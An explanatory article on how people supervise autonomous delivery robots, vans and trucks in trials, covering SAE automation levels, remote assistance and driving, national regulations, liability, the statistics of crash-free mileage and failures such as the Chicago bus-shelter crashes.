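# Human Supervision in Autonomous Delivery Vehicle Trials

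## Delivery vehicles, their supervisors and the levels of automation

An autonomous delivery vehicle carries meals, groceries, parcels or freight while software does the driving for all or part of the trip. Companies have tested such vehicles on public streets and sidewalks for roughly a decade. In most of these trials a person is still involved, whether sitting in the cab ready to take the wheel, watching camera feeds in a control room, or giving guidance when the software cannot classify what lies ahead. The term "autonomous" can therefore describe both a trial with a trained driver in every vehicle and one in which a single person at a desk oversees many vehicles.

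### The vehicles

Sidewalk robots, the smallest delivery vehicles, are knee-high to waist-high boxes on wheels that carry a meal or a bag of shopping over a mile or two. A common design weighs about 35 kg empty and moves at a brisk walking pace of about 6 km/h, though some newer ones are heavier and faster. Nobody can ride in one, so a company that wants a person nearby sends someone to walk behind it.

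Small road vehicles and vans share the street with cars. Some have no cab. Some purpose-built designs fall into the American legal class of low-speed vehicles, which is limited to 25 mph (40 km/h) and a fully loaded weight of 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg). Other vehicles are ordinary vans with added sensors, which weigh up to about 3.5 tonnes and keep up with city traffic.

A heavy truck, such as a loaded tractor-trailer, may weigh 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) and travel at 65 mph (105 km/h) on an American interstate. A common plan is for software to drive the highway between two depots, with only short stretches of surface street at either end. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) give Aurora, Kodiak Robotics and Torc Robotics as examples of this hub-to-hub model.

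The energy in a collision grows with weight and with the square of speed, so at these figures the truck carries about 300,000 times as much energy as the robot. A sidewalk robot that stops abruptly when its software fails is usually safe where it stands, or at worst blocks a crossing, but a truck that stops abruptly in a highway lane endangers everyone behind it.

### One delivery at Levels 2, 3 and 4

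Most of the industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The definitions below come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016.

Driving a small van of groceries from a supermarket to a house three kilometers away involves steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and reacting to what is on it, planning maneuvers, and signaling. SAE calls these activities together the dynamic driving task. The task does not include choosing the destination or the departure time, so the employee who sends the van out is not driving it. When hardware and software together can perform the entire task on a sustained basis, SAE calls them an automated driving system (ADS).

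The van's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer designed the system to operate. It might be the mapped streets of one suburb, with speed limits up to 25 mph, in daylight and without heavy rain. SAE points out that developers may set these limits for commercial as well as technical reasons. A narrow domain therefore does not always mean weak software.

If a sensor fails during a trip, or heavy rain takes the van outside its operational design domain (ODD), the response is called the fallback. Either a person takes over the driving, or the van comes to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Ideally the van pulls over to the curb with its hazard lights flashing, but SAE also accepts a stop in its current path.

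The level of automation depends on who does what. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout and deal with whatever the system misses. That person is the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of J3016 on NewlyPossible.org, gives a good rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

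At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. The person need not supervise it but must be ready to take over. When a sensor fails, the ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user, who may sit elsewhere and take over by wireless link.

At Level 4, the ADS also performs the fallback. Nobody has to answer an alert, and the van reaches its minimal risk condition even if nobody does, though the delivery may be late.

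Level 4 automation is more limited than people tend to assume, because it applies only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), which can be tiny. SAE classifies the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport courses for decades as Level 4. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem. SAE therefore uses the numbers to name different divisions of labor and rejects their use as a ranking.

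Level 4 also leaves plenty for people to do. A van that parks itself because a road crew has closed the street has met the definition, but getting it moving again is a separate job. The new edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, briefly describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that its short descriptions are not the definitions, but this one reflects the difference between mitigating risk and finishing the delivery, which may still need a person.

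J3016's levels of automation apply to motor vehicles on publicly accessible roadways, so a company that calls its sidewalk robot Level 4 is using the term outside the standard's scope.

### Why a Level 4 van may have a driver in it

A level of automation describes what a developer designed a system to do. The developer assigns the level, and SAE holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, accordingly attributed the level to Waymo in its account of an incident with a Waymo robotaxi, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It wrote that Waymo "refers to" the system as Level 4.

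Companies can also use the Level 4 label well before their product is ready. PlusAI, which makes driving software for trucks, aims to deploy it commercially in factory-built Level 4 trucks in 2027, Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The company put its own "safety case readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026, so by its own measure its safety case was still incomplete.

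A test driver often sits in the cab until the developer trusts the system to drive alone. Under SAE's rules, a system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even though the test driver has to supervise it and step in. In practice, that work is hard to tell apart from a Level 2 driver's. The rule is sensible, since otherwise the same software would change by two levels whenever a test driver got in or out. But the level alone is not enough to establish who was supposed to catch mistakes on a given day. That also requires knowing who was in the vehicle or supervising it remotely, and what they could do.

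If a design relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, SAE would class it as Level 3. A company may let someone in a control room take over when a sensor fails, but the van counts as Level 4 only if it can perform the fallback without them.

### The supervisors

Most of the people involved have one of six roles. SAE formally defines two of them, the remote assistant and the remote driver. The names for the other four are working terms, and companies often use their own.

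| Role | What they see | What they can do | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver (in the driver's seat) | The road itself, the vehicle's motion, the system's displays | Steer, brake and accelerate at once | The ADS while engaged, under the safety driver's watch; the safety driver after a takeover |
| Onboard observer (in the vehicle, without full controls or not expected to use them) | The road itself, sometimes a status screen | Report problems; in some vehicles, press a stop button | The ADS |
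| Remote monitor | Camera pictures, location, vehicle status | Raise an alarm or call in a colleague | The ADS |
| Remote assistant | Camera pictures, the objects the system has detected, its request for help | Answer a question, approve a maneuver, suggest a path | The ADS |
| Remote driver | Live video and vehicle data, slightly delayed by the network | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | The remote driver |
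| Field crew | The vehicle itself, usually after it has stopped | Restart, repair, tow or manually drive it away | Nobody while it stands; a crew member who drives it |

The same person may hold several of these roles within minutes. For example, a remote assistant becomes a remote driver if they suggest a path around a parked truck, see the van fail to follow it and then take over the steering.

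The remote assistant has lately received the most industry attention of the six. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program run by an SAE affiliate, published a voluntary best practice with common terms for how companies train and qualify remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). Field crews have received much less attention. SAE includes repairs and breakdowns in a general list of "fleet operations", alongside payment and dispatch.

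### Assisting or driving

The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving determines who is driving. People have drawn it in many ways, including by how often the remote person steps in, who starts the exchange and how much of the driving that person does. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single test, based on what the vehicle does with the remote person's input. The paper comes from researchers at German universities and research institutes, the car-parts supplier Valeo and T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom company.

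They divide driving software into three stages. In the Sense stage, the software uses camera and lidar data to locate the van, identify the objects around it and predict where they will go. In the Plan stage, it selects an action, such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path. In the Act stage, a controller turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If the software uses the remote person's input only in Sense or Plan, the person is assisting and the ADS is driving. If the input goes into Act, the person is driving.

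Suppose the grocery van stops because its software cannot classify a dark patch on the road. If a person at a desk labels the patch a shadow, they contribute to Sense. If they draw a path around it, they contribute to Plan, and the van's software can still check that path and reject it. If they turn a steering wheel that turns the van's front wheels, they are driving remotely.

Whether a remote worker is driving or assisting depends on how the vehicle's software uses their input, not on their equipment. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who has a steering wheel and pedals, but the software treats their movements only as a hint about whether a patch of ground is safe to drive over, so this is still assistance. By the same logic, a person using a keyboard could be driving remotely.

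This test is clearer than counting interventions, and it should help engineers and regulators who have been misunderstanding one another. However, outsiders can rarely apply it. A visitor to a control room can see the steering wheels, screens and mice, but cannot tell which stage of the software receives the input. Outsiders depend on the developer for that information, as they do for the level of automation.

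A remote assistant's answer can matter a great deal even when the ADS is driving. According to NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the ADS was driving the whole time.

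Their paper does address part of this problem. When an assistant directs a vehicle into an area that its own software would have avoided, the ADS may no longer prevent collisions reliably, and they hold that the assistant must keep watching. They leave watching optional inside the ODD.

### Where usage still differs

One disagreement is over whether monitoring counts as a separate kind of remote operation. Hans, who works for the remote-driving company Vay, and Walter say it does, and define it as work in which the person can send high-level commands but cannot take over any of the driving task. Shi and colleagues say it does not, because nobody can watch effectively without knowing what they are watching for and what to do about it. That is a fair point about how to operate a vehicle, but it is still possible to employ someone who only watches, and that job needs a name.

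The stop button is also hard to classify. Shi and colleagues report that Wolf and others proposed a separate category in 2025, "remote intervention", for a person who orders a safe stop, switches off the ADS or sounds the horn. But the 2026 paper, which Wolf also co-wrote, gives shutting down a defective vehicle as an example of remote assistance.

SAE and the British Standards Institution define "remote" differently. Under SAE's 2021 definitions, a remote driver can sit in the back seat as long as they do not use the built-in controls, whereas the British Standards Institution's guide to remote operation puts the remote driver outside the vehicle.

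The literature defines "teleoperation" inconsistently, so SAE avoids the term. Some writers use it only for remote driving, while Shi and colleagues also include remote assistance. A company that says it "teleoperates" its robots may therefore mean that staff steer them remotely or that staff only help occasionally. German law adds the term "technical supervisor" for a person who can approve or suggest a maneuver, which the vehicle must still be able to reject. Under the 2026 paper's definitions, this person is a remote assistant. Despite the title, the law does not generally require the technical supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

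## Why trials keep a human supervisor

Companies keep a person with their vehicles for several reasons, and an observer on the street can't easily tell which one applies. The law may require a supervisor. An insurer, a truck maker or a city may want someone to be responsible for the vehicle. Someone has to unload the groceries and talk to the police. The company may also lack evidence that its software is safe without a supervisor.

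A trial may keep a safety driver because the law requires one, even if the software is ready. Uber and the British developer Wayve began London's first paid robotaxi service on September 3, 2026, with 15 cars and a licensed driver in each. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, calls the reason "legal rather than technical". Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a driver must sit in the driver's seat and stay legally responsible for the whole journey. A permit for driverless services had existed since May 15, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage. The legal requirement does not show whether Wayve could run the cars safely without drivers.

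### What the law requires

| Rules | Who must supervise | From where | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, supervised trials (2023 code) | A licensed safety driver or operator who watches throughout | In the vehicle or elsewhere | Override the ADS and take control at any time |
| Great Britain, pilot scheme (2026) | Nobody need watch the driving, but the operator must detect and respond to problems | Usually a control room | Advice only |
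| Germany, autonomous vehicles (2021 act) | A technical supervisor, who need not watch continuously | Usually a control room | Approve a maneuver or switch the vehicle off |
| Germany, remote driving (2025 ordinance) | A remote driver, with one vehicle at a time | A control station in Germany | Full control |
| California, heavy trucks (2026 rules) | A safety driver in the first test phase | The cab | Full control |
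| Washington DC (2012 act) | A driver ready to take over | The driver's seat | Full control |
| Japan, Level 4 services (rules from 2023) | A designated supervisor | In the vehicle or at a remote post | Handle stops and crashes; need not drive |

**Great Britain** has two sets of rules. The older set, in the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), covers trials with a safety driver. A company needs no permit for these trials, but it must have a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". That person can be outside the vehicle, but they must hold the right class of license, have a full view of the road ahead, and watch both the traffic and the system. They must be able to step in even when the system gives no warning. Away from public roads, an emergency stop control is enough if the vehicle cannot exceed 15 mph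 (24 km/h).

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (March 2026) sets out the newer rules, which cover vehicles with no safety driver. The system must perform the entire driving task "without being controlled or monitored by an individual". Staff may assist it remotely, but only with advice.

If a company moves its safety driver from the cab to a desk, where they watch one van constantly and can brake it, the 2023 code still allows the trial. But the van would not qualify for the pilot scheme, because a van that somebody must monitor does not count as driving itself. To qualify, the company has to show that the van can drive safely without anyone watching it, so removing the driver from the cab is not enough.

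A grocery company that wants to run a driverless van goes through roughly these steps:

1. It discusses its plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles before it applies.
2. It submits an application that describes the vehicles, the deployment area and dates, the ODD, the maintenance arrangements, and any remote operations, including where staff will carry them out.
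3. Officials make a preliminary assessment, for which they may ask to see the system drive.
4. The company obtains type approval or individual approval for the van, as it would for any vehicle that it wants to register.
5. Assessors audit how the company developed the ADS, review its safety case, and run their own spot checks on roads, on a track and in simulation. They also examine the operator's procedures on paper and then on site.
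6. The Vehicle Certification Agency issues a vehicle special order, which exempts the named vehicles from rules they cannot meet. The department's example is the rule against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The order comes with conditions, incident reports among them, and officials can revoke it if the company breaks them.
7. The Secretary of State for Transport lists the van as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and its registration record can then show this.

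Carrying passengers also requires an automated passenger services permit, which needs the consent of the local licensing authority. According to *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the first permits are expected to last 12 to 18 months. A van that carries only groceries doesn't need this permit, so London's authorities lack the formal veto over it that they have over a robotaxi.

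Vehicle approval is a different obstacle for delivery companies. Many purpose-built delivery vehicles have no driver's seat or manual controls, and the Department for Transport expects that such vehicles are "unlikely to be approvable" under current vehicle rules. For now, the easiest vehicles to approve for driverless use are those built with a driver's seat and manual controls.

**Germany** regulates self-driving vehicles separately from vehicles driven remotely by a person. Its autonomous-driving act came into force in July 2021 and the detailed ordinance a year later, according to the transport ministry's draft of the later remote-driving rules, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024). The act created the role of technical supervisor.

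The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), in force since December 1, 2025, sets much stricter rules for remote driving. The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver whenever they are steering or ought to be. They must be at least 21, have held the right license for three consecutive years, and work directly for the company that keeps the vehicle. They and their equipment must be in Germany. They may drive only one vehicle at a time and may not carry dangerous goods.

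A state authority must also approve the area in which the company drives remotely. It can require a safety driver on board for an initial period, or forbid the vehicle from carrying goods. Remote driving in Germany can therefore begin with two people responsible for one van, which saves little or no labor. The ordinance expires in November 2030, and until then each vehicle keeper must fund independent research into its effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers.

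On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Trucking Dive reports that a truck manufacturer must test for 500,000 miles (about 805,000 km) with a safety driver, then for another 500,000 miles without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington, adds that permit, reporting and enforcement rules have become tighter for all autonomous vehicles, including small ones.

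A test vehicle with an empty cab can still have a human supervisor. When California first allowed driverless tests, in 2018, it required a remote operator for each test vehicle. The operator had to monitor the vehicle and be able to talk to anyone inside it, but did not have to be able to drive it.

Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012 allowed an autonomous vehicle on public roads only with a driver in the control seat, prepared to take over at any moment. This ruled out vehicles supervised only remotely and vehicles without a control seat.

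Japan, by contrast, has allowed companies to run Level 4 services since April 2023 with permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. The company must appoint a supervisor, in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post, whose main duties begin when the automated driving ends or a crash happens. Sidewalk robots form a separate class with a top speed of 6 km/h, and their operators only have to notify the commission.

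These rules differ in where the person sits and, more importantly, in the person's role. In Washington DC and under Britain's 2023 code, the supervisor is a backup driver. In Japan and under the British pilot scheme, the system is responsible for the driving and the person deals with the consequences. A company that advertises "human oversight" could mean either role.

### Liability, and who else can insist on a supervisor

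A human supervisor makes it easier, at least on paper, to establish who was responsible for a crash, because the law already covers human drivers. The private hire driver in a Wayve car remains responsible for the journey, and the German remote driver is the legal driver of a van that may be many kilometers away.

A safety driver may make it harder for a victim to claim compensation. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the injured person does not have to prove negligence. But the vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), from the law firm Anthony Gold, says that a required safety driver "would appear to exclude strict liability from applying entirely",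 though the answer would depend on the mode in which the vehicle was operating.

If they are right, a cyclist hit by a supervised van may have to prove that somebody was at fault, while one hit by a driverless van from the pilot scheme could claim directly from the van's insurer. Oddly, the supervisor might prevent some injuries but would make compensation for the rest harder to get.

Insurers have decades of claims from human drivers and very few from driverless vans, so a cautious insurer has reason to want a person on board. Registration in Germany legally requires a policy that covers the remote driver's own liability. In Britain, the law requires the policy for a pilot trial to state the use and duration, and to cover the insurer's duty to pay for accidents the vehicle causes while driving itself.

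Supervision also changes what insurers have to investigate. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*, a briefing on the Wayve service, lists questions insurers are likely to ask: whether the ADS was engaged, whether it was inside its design domain, what the sensors detected, and whether it prompted the safety driver to take over. The Department for Transport's 2023 code calls for a recorder that can show at least who or what was controlling the vehicle. Without that record, the company and its safety driver could each blame the other.

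Vehicle makers can also ask for a person behind the wheel. In May 2025, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks because PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked it to.

Cities have the most obvious leverage over passenger services. TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, indicated that no autonomous vehicle then operating in the UK met London's regulatory requirements, Mondaq reported in an article on the pilot scheme. Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra* reports that TfL had not yet published its criteria for consenting to driverless services when the Wayve service started. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses possible criteria beyond crashes, including congestion, accessibility and how vehicles interact with emergency services.

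Trials may also keep a safety driver because of concern about jobs, regardless of how well the software performs. London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers, and Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, told The Irish Times that politics could slow deployment "even if the technology is ready" (*Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets*, 2026). Fu was talking about taxis, but van drivers and truckers also have jobs at stake.

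### Work other than driving

A delivery driver spends much of the day out of the driver's seat, finding the right entrance, carrying crates upstairs, dealing with customers who are not at home and taking back damaged items. An automated driving system does none of this, so a company that removes the driver must have customers collect their goods at the curb, send another person with the vehicle, or install a machine that can hand over the goods.

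The Department for Transport requires pilot operators to detect and respond to problems with the load, as well as the vehicle, during a journey. If a crate of milk bursts in the back of a van, a driver can easily deal with the spill, but it is difficult to deal with when nobody is on board.

Traffic law also assumes that a driver will do certain tasks by hand. American federal rules require the driver of a truck that has broken down on a highway to set out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. In California, heavy autonomous trucks must still stop at Highway Patrol weigh stations. Germany's remote-driving ordinance requires the vehicle keeper to have somebody check the warning lights, cameras and audio link every day before the first trip.

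Police officers and firefighters need someone to talk to, and a supervisor can fill that role. Regulators who allow empty vehicles have had to require procedures instead. A British pilot operator must have an incident plan that explains how emergency crews can get into the vehicle, stop it from moving, and shift it even when it is damaged. It must also show firefighters where the electrical systems are. In California, companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency-response provisions to July 1, 2026.

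The supervisor's remaining job is to rescue a vehicle that is safe but stuck. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London* relays an Autocar report that a Wayve car stopped in Whitehall behind a car parked in the middle of the road. The Wayve car had apparently taken the parked car for the end of a line of traffic, and the safety driver had to drive around it. Nobody was in danger, but without the driver the car might have waited until a remote assistant noticed or another motorist intervened.

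None of this work requires a trained driver in the cab. Customers can unload their own shopping, a call center can answer the fire service, and a field crew can recover a stuck van. But each replacement costs money to set up, and a trial with two vans may not justify a call center and a standby crew when one person in the passenger seat can do all of the work. These duties are therefore a good reason to have somebody nearby in a small trial, but they do little to justify keeping one person per vehicle in a large fleet.

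### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a company has settled the legal and practical questions and wants to remove its safety drivers. Its two vans have driven a combined 10,000 km without an injury crash, but that distance is too short to rule out a high injury-crash rate.

Assume that injury crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per kilometer. The probability of driving n kilometers without a crash is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5% of the time:

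e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996

r ≈ 3/n

If a trial covers 10,000 km without an injury crash, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the crash rate at 3 per 10,000 km, or one injury crash per 3,333 km. At that rate, about one in twenty trials of this length would still finish without an injury crash.

In 2022 the United States had about 1.66 million police-reported injury crashes over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. That is one per 1.9 million miles, or about 3.1 million km. The upper bound for the two vans is more than 900 times this rate for human drivers.

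The upper bound does not show that the vans are dangerous, because it is not an estimate of their injury crash rate. They could be ten times safer than a human driver and have the same record, since 10,000 km is too short a distance to distinguish an excellent van from a terrible one. The company would need about 9.3 million km without an injury crash to bring the upper bound down to the human rate.

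Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes even more driving to put an upper limit on their rate. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 250 million miles, or about 402 million km, without a death. A hundred vans each driving 100 km every day would need 110 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the constant in the formula would rise from 3 to about 4.7, and the required distance would rise to nearly 400 million miles.

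The required test distance also grows as human drivers become safer. The American road death rate has been falling since 2021, and at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would be about 273 million miles.

All these figures are for parity with human drivers. Showing that a system is twice as safe would take twice the distance. The comparison is also rough, because national averages mix highways with suburbs and drunk drivers with sober ones, while a delivery van might drive only on quiet streets at 25 mph. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets, who might crash more or less often than the average.

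The formula also assumes that the system being tested stays the same, but developers update their software constantly, and an update that fixes one fault may introduce another. If companies counted only the kilometers driven since their last major update, most would have very few. To count them all, they would have to assume that the old version's record applies to the new one, which a skeptic would dispute.

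California requires many more miles than most delivery trials cover, but still too few to show that a truck is as safe as a human driver. If a truck completes 500,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury crash rate is one per 167,000 miles, more than eleven times the rate for American traffic as a whole. For deaths, the upper bound is 500 times the national rate. The requirement is useful, however, for identifying a truck that is plainly bad.

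Waymo's robotaxis are the main exception to this shortage of mileage. The company's June 2026 figures, reported by Antena 3, cover more than 220 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes are common enough for this record to be informative about them, but for deaths it falls short of the 250 million miles required under the rule of three. The record also covers only Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate, so a company with a different van and different software can't use it as evidence of its own safety.

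### What developers offer instead of mileage

Developers reply that nobody should have to wait for deaths on the road to establish safety. I think that is right but incomplete.

The rule of three treats each kilometer as an interchangeable random trial. It does not account for what engineers know about how the van detects pedestrians or what it does when a sensor fails.

Testing can concentrate on rare, dangerous events. A van may drive a very long way before a child runs out between two parked cars, but a crew on a closed course can stage the event with a dummy dozens of times a day. In simulation, engineers can vary the child's speed, the light and the gap between the cars over many thousands of runs. The Department for Transport accepts this reasoning in its 2023 code and warns companies not to rely on public trials for the full range of situations a system must handle. Companies are to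 start with bench tests and simulation, then move to closed tracks, and only then to public roads.

The same arithmetic applies to staged tests. If the van stops for the dummy in all of 300 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1% per encounter. Simulation can push that bound much lower, but the result is only as reliable as the simulated cameras, pedestrians and brakes, and it covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Road driving is a slow way to collect evidence, but it reveals situations nobody thought of, such as a car abandoned in the middle of Whitehall.

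A safety case is meant to combine these kinds of evidence to support each step of a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the grocery van, the overall claim might be that it can drive safely in one suburb, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Narrower claims would support it: that the van detects pedestrians in time, stops safely when a sensor fails, and ends the trip when it detects heavy rain. Evidence for the first of these might come from track tests, and evidence for the second from deliberately disconnecting sensors. Developers then test the van on real streets to check whether the simulator's predictions hold there.

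Companies also write safety cases for supervised trials, but they argue them differently. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a British specification, applies to trials in which a person in the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. The safety case for such a trial can rely on the safety driver to brake in response to many hazards. To remove the driver, the company has to find every part of the argument that depends on them and substitute another safeguard, such as a second sensor, a lower speed limit, or a route that avoids a particular street. If it cannot, the supervisor has to stay, regardless of how many kilometers the van has driven.

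The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it. The company chooses the claims and the tests, and has every incentive to find them convincing. PlusAI's readiness score, for instance, is the company's own rating of its argument, and nobody can convert it into crashes per kilometer. British assessors therefore audit the development process and run their own spot checks.

Even then, approval is a matter of judgment. The British pilot scheme requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the draft safety principles for the permanent regime use a similar standard and define it through driving behavior, without numerical targets. The trade body supports that choice and considers the standard materially higher than that of the average driver. It may be right, but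 without a number, outsiders will find it hard to check whether a vehicle has met the standard.

California requires both mileage and a safety case, which seems sensible because each covers some of the other's weaknesses. In the first of its two phases, a crash-free record reflects both the software and the safety driver, and a good driver can make poor software look safe. To judge the software from those miles, the company has to know which crashes the driver prevented. In the second phase, there is no safety driver, so the record reflects the truck's own driving.

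## The failures supervisors are meant to catch

Some failures are easy for a supervisor to catch. For example, a robot with a flat battery on a quiet sidewalk sends an alert and can wait an hour for help. But if a van's software misses a pedestrian, the van sends no alert, and someone has to brake within a second or two.

### What reaches the control room

*Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study from the University of Haifa and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes when delivery robots need people. The researchers interviewed 15 people from five countries who work on delivery robots or on systems for operating them remotely. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers coded the first transcripts independently, settled their disagreements, and used the resulting codebook to sort the rest into themes.

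The interviewees described seven kinds of trouble: people who interfere with the robot, lost connections, blocked sidewalks, bad ground or weather, difficult crossings, legal restrictions, and breakdowns. Seven of the 15 named communication as a primary obstacle. Operators try remote assistance first and remote driving second, and they send a field crew if the robot has tipped over or lost its connection. One interviewee complained that operators send a crew too quickly because they lose patience with the troubleshooting script for resetting cameras and restarting the onboard computer.

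The study can't show how common each problem is. Its sample is small and includes no regulators, and confidentiality kept the researchers from seeing most companies' scripts. The list probably also overrepresents failures that robots detect, since operators often learn of a problem from an alert. If a robot misreads a traffic light and crosses an empty road, the control room gets no call, so nobody can report the error to an interviewer.

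### Errors that trigger no alert

A remote assistant who only answers requests cannot catch an error that the system does not detect. Suppose a company's software makes 100 dangerous errors and requests help with 80 of them. Even a perfect assistant would miss the other 20, and extra staff or a faster network would not help. In those 20 cases, another road user has to get out of the way unless somebody is already watching and can stop the vehicle.

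The developer can make the software send requests for help more often. If it sends one whenever its confidence in reading a traffic light falls below 90%, raising the threshold to 99% would mean that a person checks more of the doubtful readings. That person would also check many correct readings, so the company would need more staff. Misreadings with a confidence score of 99% or higher would still get through, because the software that misreads the light also calculates the score.

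Detection is not enough either. In the Austin school-bus case, the Waymo car sent the right question, but the person who answered it was wrong. Putting someone in the vehicle with a brake pedal is also not enough. In 2018, Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was not watching the road.

The table below classifies the failures. The times are rough estimates for sidewalk robots and slow vans. Supervisors would usually have less time with a truck at highway speed.

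| Failure | Time to act | Does the system detect it? | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missed or misread | 1–3 seconds | Usually not | Safety driver; remote driver already watching |
| Wrong prediction or maneuver | Often under 2 seconds | Rarely before the maneuver | Safety driver |
| Misread signal, rule or human direction | Seconds if moving, minutes if waiting | Only if the reading is doubtful | Safety driver; remote assistant if the vehicle stops and sends a request |
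| Conditions outside the ODD | Minutes for a storm, seconds for ice | Often for weather, less often for road surface | Control room, by ending trips; safety driver |
| Map or infrastructure error | Seconds to minutes | If sensors contradict the map | Safety driver; remote assistant after a stop |
| Hardware, software or network fault | Under a second to minutes | Usually for a total failure, less often for a partial one | The system's own fallback; safety driver; field crew |
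| Stop that creates a hazard | Seconds to minutes | It registers the stop but may not register the hazard | Anyone on board; remote driver; field crew |
| Tampering | Seconds to hours | Often | Remote operator with a loudspeaker; field crew |
| Failed handover | Seconds | Often not, since a person is in control | The person taking over; sometimes a second supervisor |

### Missed objects

Software can miss an object because the sensors return no usable signal, or because the software discards a real signal as noise or misclassifies the object. A van at 25 mph covers about 11 meters a second and needs about 9 meters to brake on a dry road. If its software misses a pedestrian 20 meters ahead, a safety driver has about one second to notice the mistake and hit the brake. A sidewalk robot moves more slowly and stops in a much shorter distance, so a person watching it has a better chance of stopping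 it in time.

Two robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within a few days in March 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that a Serve Robotics robot hit one in West Town on a Sunday morning. Security footage shows it rolling straight into the side panel. The following Tuesday, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of another shelter in Old Town. The city confirmed that both robots hit the glass.

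Neither company had confirmed a cause when it commented, and both were still investigating. Glass is an obvious possible cause, because cameras see through a clean pane to the street behind it, and a lidar sensor's laser pulses can pass through it or bounce away at an angle. A navigation or braking fault could produce the same result. Coco said that its robots travel at only about 5 mph and that none had hit a structure like this in more than a million miles of deliveries.

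The companies' statements do not show whether anyone was supervising either robot when it crashed. Serve said in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* that its local team cleaned up "as soon as we learned about the incident". Serve could have learned about it from an alert from the robot, a person watching the video, or a phone call from a passer-by. Another video shows the Serve robot edging away from the broken shelter, but not whether software or a remote driver was moving it.

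At 5 mph a robot covers 2.2 meters a second, so a remote driver who spotted the panel four meters ahead would have had less than two seconds before the robot reached it. They would also have seen it only through the robot's cameras. A person can infer a glass wall from its metal frame or the poster on it, which may be easier than detecting the glass itself, but only if they are watching that robot.

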